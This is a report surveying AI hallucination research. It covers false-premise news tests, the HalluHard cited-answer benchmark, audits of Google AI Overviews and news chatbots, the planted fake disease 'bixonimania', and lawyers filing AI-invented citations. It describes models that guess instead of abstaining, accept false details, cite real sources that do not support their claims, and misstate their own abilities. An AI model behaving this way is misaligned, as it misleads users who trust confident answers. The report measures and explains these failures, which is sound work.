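People often misremember the news, so the researchers also changed one detail in each of 100 English questions. For example, the BBC described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and the altered question asked who made up the group of six survivors. One option was "Six friends (including a pair of sisters) and three mountain guides", which correctly described the dead. Each of the five descriptions added up to nine people, so counting would have exposed the error. The right choice was a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

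On unaltered questions, the four models in this test scored between 88% and 96%.

| Model | Pointed out the false detail | Chose the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | about 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 scored barely above chance, which is about 17% with six options. In many of Claude's answers, the reasoning identified the false detail but the final choice was still wrong. In a conversation, such an answer would at least warn the user. Grok often chose correctly without mentioning the false detail. Suzgun and colleagues think this was because its search recovered the right facts. But the paper also equates a correct answer here with abstention, so Grok may have chosen correctly because it found nothing that fitted the question.

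That complicates the comparison with the unaltered questions, where a model scored by picking the best match. On most of the altered ones, it scored by declining to pick. GPT-5's fall from 88% to 19% therefore reflects its tendency to answer rather than abstain as well as its tendency to accept false information, and the incentive to guess discussed earlier may contribute to both. The researchers call these results suggestive because they cover four days, one language and errors that a program inserted on purpose.

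Still, ordinary questions often contain false details. In winter, someone who has last summer's timetable in mind might ask whether the 19:15 Sunday ferry takes bicycles. A search for the company's bicycle policy could return an accurate page, and the model could answer "Yes" without checking whether the 19:15 ferry runs in winter.

### What the model writes: the HalluHard test

The BBC questions check a single detail, but many people want a longer explanation with sources. HalluHard, a test that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, covers this kind of use. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One asks how survival analysis, a family of statistical methods, deals with incomplete observations. The research questions come from papers published in 2023 or earlier, half with more than 1,000 citations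 and half with 5 to 30.

After the model answers, another language model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question. This happens twice, so the model being tested gives three answers in all. Every question outside programming includes an instruction to cite sources inline for factual claims.

A program then splits the answers into individual claims and looks up the sources. HalluHard's judge, which runs on GPT-5 mini, can open the whole page or PDF and keep searching until it has enough evidence, whereas older checking tools read only the snippets that a search engine displays. The judge looks for reference failures and content-grounding failures. By the paper's definition, a claim with either is a hallucination, even if only part of the claim lacks support. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three cited subjects and checked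 up to five claims per answer, so each model's score in a subject is based on at most 1,500 claims.

Programming answers are scored differently, because programmers seldom cite sources. The judge looks for software packages, installation commands and functions that do not exist, and the whole answer fails if it contains even one. The overall average therefore combines shares of claims with shares of whole answers.

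| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law and Opus did slightly worse in programming, but the samples were small enough that both differences could easily be due to chance. Reasoning before answering did help GPT-5.2 in law, where its rate without search fell from 46.4% with reasoning off to 33.5% at the default setting. More reasoning did not consistently lower the rate, partly because the answers grew longer and cited more sources,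 each of which could be wrong.

The paper also counts the two kinds of citation failure separately for research questions. With search, Opus's reference failures fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content-grounding failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, and its content-grounding failures fell from 73.8% to 51.6%. These counts overlap because the judge also marks a claim as unsupported when its source does not exist. Subtracting the reference failures from all failures leaves the claims that cite a real source that does not support them.

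| Research questions | Source missing or misidentified | Real source, claim not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search reduced both kinds of error for Opus. For GPT-5.2, it removed most of the invented or garbled references but barely changed the share of claims that cite a real source wrongly. Nearly half of GPT-5.2's research claims still cited a real source wrongly, as the false description of SimpleQA quoted earlier did.

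One reason, Fan and colleagues suggest, is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, although the judge could. A model may then know only a paper's title and summary and guess the rest. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus preferred encyclopaedic sources, whose text is easier to access. Some of Opus's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources it could read, which is sensible for a general question but less useful to someone who needs the original research.

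### Unsupported claims and mistaken judges

HalluHard counts unsupported claims, which can be true, so a rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of what Opus wrote was false. One answer cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice that teachers should help struggling physics students with questions such as "Can you draw a diagram?" The judge rejected the claim because the book does not contain those questions. The advice may still be good, and the human annotators accepted it as a fair application of Dweck's ideas.

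The judge also errs in the other direction. It accepted a claim that a US court ruling on the trademark "Fish-Fri" sets out a general rule about puns in brand names, but a human checker found no such rule there. In another case, it rejected a real court decision because it could not confirm the volume and page numbers. On research questions, the judge agreed with two human annotators on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content decisions. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of content decisions, and most of their disagreements were about how closely a claim must follow its source. On 100 legal claims, a human checker agreed with 86% of the judge's content decisions.

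About one decision in eight is wrong, which is a large error relative to a failure rate of 30%, so small differences between models mean little. But the errors occur in both directions and are unlikely to explain a fall as large as Opus's, from 84.0% to 29.6%. Suzgun and colleagues cite a similar range from a 2025 study by Wu and others, in which 30–50% of the individual statements in medical answers may have lacked adequate support from their sources.

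### Later answers and obscure subjects

The failure rate rose from the first answer to the third in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to models building on their own mistakes. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers and repeated 34 of them (20%) later. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%). Most of the incorrect references did not reappear, so repetition can explain only part of the increase. Both models were tested without search, so we can't tell from these counts how often a search would reveal the error the second time.

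In programming, the rate fell as the conversation went on. Those conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and narrow to a question about one function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to make things up.

The researchers also wrote 350 short questions to distinguish gaps in a model's knowledge from its tendency to invent answers. Some were about real but obscure works, such as "Surface 6", a painting by Abir Karmakar. Others used the same wording about works that do not exist, such as "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by a made-up artist. Models abstained more readily on the invented works. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because an obscure work leaves some trace in the training data, enough to prompt a guess but not enough to make it reliable. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often with reasoning switched on, especially on the obscure works, but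 the effect differed between model families.

### Why short questions look nearly solved

GPT-5-thinking with search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly. Earlier results showed that even a strong model could miss half of them without search. About 3% of the test's own questions or answers contain errors, so there is little room to improve.

Search works well for these questions because one page is usually enough to answer them. The grader checks only the answer, so a model can get full marks while citing an irrelevant page. A long answer has many more chances to contain an error. If each claim had a 95% chance of being right and the errors were independent, an answer with ten claims would be entirely right 60% of the time, and one with twenty claims 36% of the time.

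Length is only part of the reason. On LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 family had error rates of around 1% even without search. HalluHard's questions cover specialised material, and each claim needs a source, so a model must find the source, read the relevant part and write only what it supports.

Error rates depend just as much on what is counted. AIgazine, summarising OpenAI's December 2025 system card (a technical report that accompanies a new model), reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. OpenAI designed the prompts to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. In HalluHard, the same model with search had a failure rate of 38.2%. All three figures can be accurate because the first counts false claims, the second counts answers with a serious mistake, and the third counts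 mostly unsupported claims on difficult subjects.

The models in these tests are about a year old, and newer ones are better at finding information. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model of that name, reports that it scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web but have short, checkable answers. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8%, and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 90.4%. Like SimpleQA, BrowseComp checks only the final answer, not the sentences and citations around it.

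The same announcement includes an "internal hallucination benchmark", on which the rate fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark seems to measure false claims by the model about its own abilities, such as which tools it can use, rather than false statements about the world.

Long cited answers have probably improved as well. In HalluHard without search or reasoning, the average rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 (August 2025) to 58.8% for GPT-5.2 (December 2025). Another year of progress should have lowered the rates with search too, but BrowseComp scores cannot show by how much.

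## Audits of chatbots and search products in public use

In an audit, outsiders ask questions of a product in public use and check its answers. Besides the model, the company's instructions, search engine, filters and rules for when to search all affect the answers, and the company can change any of them without notice. Audits since 2025 have found failure rates from about 9% to more than 60%. Some of that range comes from differences between products, but much of it comes from what the auditors asked and what they counted as a failure.

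### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. A version of Gemini writes them from web pages and links to those pages. Google says they have 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, and many of those people never chose to use a chatbot. Google has written that the summaries "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because they draw on retrieved pages.

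*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested that statement. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, a program collected the queries trending on Google in the United States and entered them in a browser with no search history. Google returned an overview for 7,583 of the 55,393 searches (13.7%), and for 64.7% of the queries phrased as questions. A language model then split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compared each with the text of the pages its overview cited.

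| Result of the comparison | Share of claims | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A cited page states it directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| The pages support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. (a page gave that time for 2025) |
| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (another page has 2023) |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the pages describe a loop around it, without entering orbit) |
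| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 |

The pages contradicted, disagreed about or did not mention 11.0% of the claims. Petrova (2026) reported the figure for general readers in November, in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*.

The figure measures whether the cited pages support the claims, not whether the claims are true. AXS may well have sold Coachella tickets, even if the cited page doesn't support that claim. An outdated claim would count as fully supported if the cited page was also out of date. Suzgun and colleagues traced most wrong answers about the news to the search, but Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's method could not have detected such errors because it accepts whatever the cited page states.

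Two people checked 100 of the language model's verdicts and disagreed with two, both too lenient. A bigger problem is that the program skipped YouTube, Facebook and other social platforms, which supplied 14.2% of the links. About 60% of the claims marked as contradicted or unmentioned came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If the skipped pages supported all those claims, the rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That is an extreme assumption, since a typical overview has eight links. Weather forecasts were also a problem, because the pages had changed by the time the program read them. Fewer than half the claims matched in the climate category, which consists mostly of forecasts.

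The overviews cited good sources. Their links averaged 0.732 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.645 for the ordinary results on the same page. But overviews with more credible sources were hardly any more faithful to them. A model can add a plausible detail to its summary just as easily when the source is credible.

Oumi, an AI company, audited AI Overviews for the New York Times and reported that about half contained facts that their sources did not support. This is compatible with Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's figure of one in nine, because Oumi counted overviews and they counted claims. In their data, 58.1% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim. Overviews averaged 13 claims each, so if the unsupported ones had been scattered at random, only about 22% of overviews would have had none, rather than the observed 41.9%. The unsupported claims must therefore cluster in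 some overviews.

Oumi also checked 4,326 overviews for accuracy and found 85% correct when Gemini 2 wrote them and 91% when Gemini 3 did, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026). But correct answers became harder to check, as the share whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56% over the same change of model, The Decoder reported. In one case listed by Search Engine Land, Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website but stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction.

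Google objected that Oumi had used a flawed benchmark that did not reflect what people search for. The benchmark was presumably SimpleQA, which has exactly as many questions as there were overviews. Many of its questions are about facts so obscure that few people would search for them. The trending queries in the larger study are closer to real searches, although just over half were about sport. TechSpot adds that Oumi relied on AI to judge the answers and that Google can produce different overviews for the same query seconds apart. TechSpot also quotes Google's finding that Gemini 3 hallucinates 28% of the time without search. If that figure refers to the same questions, searching removed about two-thirds of the errors.

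### News questions graded by journalists

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, audited chatbots' answers to questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems affected 31%, and 20% had major accuracy issues, including invented details and outdated information.

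The 45% is therefore not a rate of false statements, because an answer could be entirely true and still fail for giving no source. Sourcing problems contributed heavily to Gemini's result. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. According to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025), 72% of Gemini's answers had missing or wrong attributions, against 24% or less for the others. Without Gemini, the average rate of significant issues would have been about 34%.

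Some of the errors were plainly factual. Perplexity stated that surrogacy is illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law does not regulate it. The blog Status-Q (2025) describes two others. Copilot named Francis as pope shortly after Leo's election in May 2025, and mentioned in the same answer that Francis was dead. When asked about bird flu, it used a BBC article almost 20 years old to report that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

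The BBC had run a smaller test earlier in 2025. It put 100 news questions to each chatbot and asked for BBC sources where possible. DIGIT reported that the reviewers found significant issues in 51% of answers and factual errors in about one in five. They also found that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article cited. Tech Brew later wrote that the 51% "contained errors", which is more than double the rate of factual errors the BBC found. The EBU reports improvement since the first study but warns against comparing the two sets of results directly, because the first study covers only one publisher and the second covers many.

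Broadcasters have an interest in these results because they compete with chatbots for audiences, and the EBU campaigns for rules on how AI companies use news. That does not make the grading wrong, but it probably helps explain why graders penalized missing credits so heavily.

### Rankings that disagree

More recent audits still find large differences between products, though not always the same differences. In October 2026, before the US midterm elections, Dewey Square Group, a consultancy working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven products on real voters' questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's account of the results. In that account, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude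 gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a similar ranking on the company's own benchmark of news answers. About 30% of the answers contained at least one verifiable factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Differences in how much each chatbot writes may explain part of the gap. In HalluHard, by contrast, Claude with search did better than GPT-5.2. When the British consumer group Which? tested six AI tools on consumer questions, Perplexity came first and ChatGPT fifth.

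An audit can establish that Claude gave voters in one Michigan congressional district registration deadlines that were too late, but not why it did so. The search may have returned a page from the previous election cycle, or the product may not have searched at all. The tests also covered different subjects at different times, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking of reliability.

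### Outdated answers and answers that change

Most audits ask each question once. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. For the first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff graded answers to 22 questions by hand. They used five criteria:

- factuality, including whether the answer represents the evidence correctly;
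- transparency about sources and uncertainty;
- timeliness;
- consistency over time and between different wordings;
- civic responsibility, which covers balance and not spreading misinformation.

The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that five models were tested. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, apparently about the same report, identifies them as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

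The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so the answer could match a web page and still be wrong for the person asking.

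In a handful of cases, Full Fact found clear failures of consistency, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Auditors can catch such failures only by repeating the question. Suppose an auditor asked a chatbot every day from October to December when the last Sunday ferry leaves. The answer should change from 19:15 to 17:40 when the winter timetable starts on 1 November. The chatbot might give the new time a week late, or switch back and forth between the two times for a month. An auditor who asked only once, on a day when the answer was correct, would miss either error.

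Such changes can occur by chance, since the software picks among likely tokens. The search results may also have changed, or the company may have updated the product. Ten weeks of daily questions would yield about 1,540 answers per chatbot on only 22 subjects, so the design is good for measuring stability but weak for estimating how often a chatbot is wrong in general.

In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, both before and after publishing its own articles on them. It counted dozens of major errors on subjects including AI-generated images, wars and royal quarrels, and multiple models gave misinformation even after the articles had appeared. The errors made after publication are more informative, because a correct page existed and the chatbot either missed it or did not use it. Before publication, a chatbot may have had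 nothing reliable to find.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, also tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. The chatbots did so 18% of the time in 2024 and 35% in 2025 (NewsGuard, 2025). NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for eleven chatbots in January 2026. NewsGuard chose the ten claims in that round because they were false and spreading, so the rate applies to a kind of question that most people rarely ask.

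### Legal tools that retrieve real cases

General chatbots had invented cases that lawyers then filed in court. Legal research companies had a strong argument that their AI products should not do this, because the products retrieve real cases from a legal database. LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as free of hallucination.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put just over 200 questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered their questions and scoring in advance and ran the tests in spring 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support the claim attributed to it.

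By that standard, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in about 17% of their answers and Westlaw's tool in about 33%. GPT-4, working without retrieval, did so in 43%. Retrieval helped, but the remaining errors were harder to spot because the cited cases usually existed. Asked about the legal standard for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI gave the one from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. When asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage, Ask Practical Law AI supplied reasons, although she had joined the majority.

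A tool can also have a low error rate because it answers fewer questions fully. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, so its 17% error rate is less impressive than the same rate for Lexis+ AI, which answered 65% of the questions accurately. These percentages describe earlier versions of the tools, which have changed since 2024.

### How old figures stay in use

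In a March 2025 study, researchers at the Tow Center gave eight chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked each one for the headline, publisher, date and link. More than 60% of the answers were wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that the tools also invented links and cited copies of articles on other sites instead of the originals.

The Tow Center tested only whether chatbots could trace a passage of text to its source. It chose excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, so the chatbots were failing at something a search engine did well. But few people use a chatbot for this. The 60% figure measures failures on this task by products from early 2025, and is not an estimate of how often chatbots are wrong about the news.

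Headline figures are still quoted after the products they measured have changed, because an audit takes months and nobody repeats it for each new model. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting the EBU's 45%. That figure was about a year old, since the question about the pope shows that some of the answers date from soon after May 2025. The accuracy of Google's overviews rose six percentage points in roughly four months when Gemini 3 replaced Gemini 2. A year-old rate may be too high for a product that has improved, or too low for one whose maker has cut back on searching to save money.

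### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Products | Questions | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | AI Overviews, spring 2026 | 55,393 trending searches | A claim that the cited pages do not support | 11% of claims |
| Oumi | AI Overviews, February 2026 | 4,326, apparently from SimpleQA | A wrong answer | 9% of answers |
| EBU and BBC | Four chatbots, 2025 | News, in 14 languages | A significant issue, including poor sourcing | 45% of answers |
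| Bot Mutiny, from NPR | Seven products, October 2026 | Real voters' questions | Outdated or inaccurate voting information | 13.9% of answers |
| Full Fact | Leading chatbots, 2026 | 22, repeated for ten weeks | Failure on any of five criteria | Mixed, with no single rate |
| Magesh and colleagues | Three legal tools, 2024 | Just over 200 on US law | Wrong law or an unsupported citation | 17–33% of answers |
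| Tow Center | Eight chatbots, early 2025 | Excerpts to trace to their source | A wrong headline, publisher, date or link | Over 60% of answers |

The same answer could score very differently from one audit to another. Suppose a product answers the ferry question with ten claims: the correct time, eight other true details from the timetable and the invented rule about checking in 20 minutes early. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery would count one unsupported claim in ten. Oumi would mark the answer as accurate because the time is right. The whole answer would fail under the legal study's rules. The EBU's journalists would have to judge whether an invented check-in rule was a significant issue.

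The choice of questions matters as much. Trending searches are mostly about popular subjects with plenty of recent coverage. Legal questions with a false premise, and questions about false claims chosen because they are spreading, are much harder. None of these audits used a random sample of users' questions, which only the companies could easily draw. The audits also differ in who or what judges the answers. Journalists can recognise misleading emphasis that a program would miss, but a program can check a set as large as 98,020 claims.

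All of these auditors observe the answer a user would receive. If the product answers "19:15", they can see that it is wrong and open the link beside it, but not whether the product searched, which pages it opened or what text reached the model. The July blog, a skipped search or a memory of the summer timetable could each produce that answer. Copilot's answer about the pope is suggestive, because it included the news of Francis's death, which should have ruled out its conclusion. But only a log of the retrieved pages could show what Copilot had been given.

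Users see even less than auditors because they rarely open the links. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Users also get little warning of errors from the wording of the answers. *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (Axios, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found that Google's AI features gave right and wrong answers with similar confidence.

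The audits also seldom include a human baseline. Nobody asked junior lawyers to answer the 200 legal questions in the time that the tools took, or voters to find their own registration deadlines with an ordinary search engine. The Decoder argues that websites contain mistakes too, and that AI Overviews should be judged by whether people end up with more correct information than they would have had otherwise. The comparison of source credibility partly addresses this, and Google's summaries did better in it than the results beneath them. There is no such comparison for the accuracy of the claims. A traveller who opened the ferry company's timetable might also read the wrong column, and without knowing how often that happens, we cannot tell from an error rate of 9% or 14% whether the product leaves its users better or worse informed.

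## Case reports: a planted fake disease, court filings and invented references

A case report describes a single incident in which a false statement reached someone, and often the consequences. A well-documented case proves that an error can happen, but case reports can't show how often it happens, because people report only the errors they notice, and nobody knows how many times others used the same tools without a problem. Auditors know how many questions they asked, so they can calculate an error rate for those questions.

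### A disease that did not exist

In early 2024, researchers led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg in Sweden invented an eye condition called bixonimania. Blue light from screens supposedly caused it, and the symptoms were sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. She told Feltman in the interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students how a language model could turn a loose mention of a condition into a full-blown disease. The first blog post about bixonimania appeared in March. Two preprints, research papers posted online before other scientists have reviewed them, followed on 26 April and 6 May.

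The team left plain signs that the papers were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and neither his university nor its city exists. In the acknowledgements, the team thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and listed the Galactic Triad among the funders. They also wrote in the text that the entire paper and its 50 participants were made up.

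Chatbots were already presenting the condition as real that April. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting in Nature, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini answered that excessive exposure to blue light causes it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some answers responded to questions that named bixonimania and so implied that it existed. Others responded to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light, and these are stronger evidence because the chatbot had to supply the name itself.

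When Osmanovic Thunström described pink eyelids, the first suggestions were conjunctivitis and allergies. Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled out other explanations and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. She does not say how often conversations ended this way.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the demonstration around training data, especially Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use to train models. But the chatbots that answered in April probably found the pages through live web search, which she also mentions, because developers collect training text months before they release a model and the first blog post was only weeks old. Feltman suggests that several popular chatbots might still have offered the diagnosis in 2025, and by then the pages could have reached them through training data or search.

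Gemini's answer about blue light was a factual error but apparently not a faithfulness error, since the papers did blame blue light and Gemini repeated their claim correctly. Summarizing a whole paper without mentioning its admission that it was made up would misrepresent it, but search tools often give a model only an extract, which might not include the admission.

Search made this error possible. Without it, a model in April 2024 would have had no text about bixonimania. It might have declined to answer or made up its own definition, but it could not have repeated the team's. The experiments with conflicting documents suggest that a model follows a page most readily when its training gave it little information that could contradict the page, as was the case with bixonimania. Search can also bring in a correction. After Nature described the hoax in April 2026, several chatbots began to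 answer correctly.

A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, also described bixonimania as an emerging condition, citing one of the preprints. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made language models more likely to treat the disease as real. Before the retraction, anyone checking a chatbot's answer could have found a journal article that seemed to confirm it.

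Jokes can cause the same kind of error in a search product. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews advised a user to eat at least one small rock a day, which came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Google explained that few web pages discuss the question seriously and that a geological software company had republished the article on its site. Another overview recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to hold the cheese in place, which came from an old joke on the forum Reddit. An audit like Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's could mark both answers as supported.

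### Court filings

Other falsehoods reach the public through a person who could have checked them first. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations, Charlotin recounts that the claimant's lawyers had limited access to federal case law, used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When their opponents and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 a New York judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

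ChatGPT did not offer web search to the general public when the lawyers prepared that brief, so it could rely only on what it had learned in training. Search does not rule out such errors. In a 2025 case before the High Court in London, a trainee barrister supplied five fabricated citations. She accepted that they might have come from AI-generated digests of Google or Safari search results, according to Law360's *England and Wales High Court rebukes lawyers for non-existent AI-generated authorities* (2025). If so, a search product may have produced them without her opening a chatbot.

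In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled on a lawyer's use of a specialist legal AI tool in *United States of America v. John C. Farris*. The lawyer had been appointed to represent a defendant in a criminal appeal. According to *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*, by the law firm Reed Smith, he had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant, and generate first drafts of the briefs. He did not check the results properly, and the main brief contained inaccurate quotations and misstated what a court had decided in a real case.

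These are content-grounding failures. An extract published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) shows that the judges' first clue was the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". When they reviewed the briefs, they found three problematic citations. The court removed the lawyer from the appeal and denied him payment for his work on it, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

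UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *Farris* and the controlled tests of legal research tools as evidence that retrieval does not prevent errors. The case supports that point but does not show which step went wrong.

### What the count of court cases measures

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on how common the problem was. By late November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Eleven months earlier, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported 712 cases, about 90% of them from 2025.

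In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 over an AI-drafted brief and wrote that the problem showed no sign of abating. Charlotin's counts have since started to fall, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mainly credits better models and tools, and he no longer thinks the problem is major, given how few cases there are.

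Some of the fall may be temporary, because the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which with the earlier 712 makes 2,102. The database total is 232 higher, apparently because Charlotin has kept finding and adding older decisions. The first three quarters of 2026 contain 1,273 cases, about twice as many as the database held for 2025 when that year ended.

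The number of false citations could also have changed differently from the number of recorded cases. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on fabricated material, so the database omits false citations that both the judge and the other side miss. If lawyers now file fewer invented cases but more subtle misstatements of real ones, as in *Farris*, courts may catch a smaller share of the errors, and the number of recorded cases would fall even if the total did not.

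Calculating an error rate from the count would also require the number of filings people prepared with AI, which is unknown but probably rising. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates (law students on summer placements) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use has grown as quickly elsewhere in the legal system, errors per use may have fallen faster than the number of cases.

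Hicks adds that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. A British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), has a similar mix. It provisionally classifies 64% of 100 entries as involving people or companies without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms. Lee, a barrister, warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many people in each group use AI and how often courts catch their errors.

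Lee's collection includes suspected and disputed cases, so an entry does not prove that anyone used AI. The source of a false citation can be unclear, as in a High Court case decided in autumn 2026. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, had referred three times to a non-existent 2024 decision, *R v J*, in its written reasons for continuing a prosecution. The prosecutor explained that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real case from 2009, but the defence objected that the principles in question did not appear there either. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges did not set out how the citation came to be in the record. They called the episode unsatisfactory but held that it made no difference to the outcome. The CPS had admitted in July that AI was the source of non-existent cases in a separate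 extradition appeal, which is reason to suspect AI here too, but not proof.

False citations can do harm even when they do not change the outcome of a case. Judge Linda Kevins of New York's Supreme Court warned in January 2026 that they waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party. They may also damage the reputations of judges whose names appear on invented opinions, as Citizen Digital reports in *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*.

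### References in scientific papers

An invented reference can last longer in a journal article than in a court filing, where the opposing side has a reason to look it up. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which the same researchers flagged thousands of suspected fabrications in open-access papers from PubMed Central, a large archive of biomedical research. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

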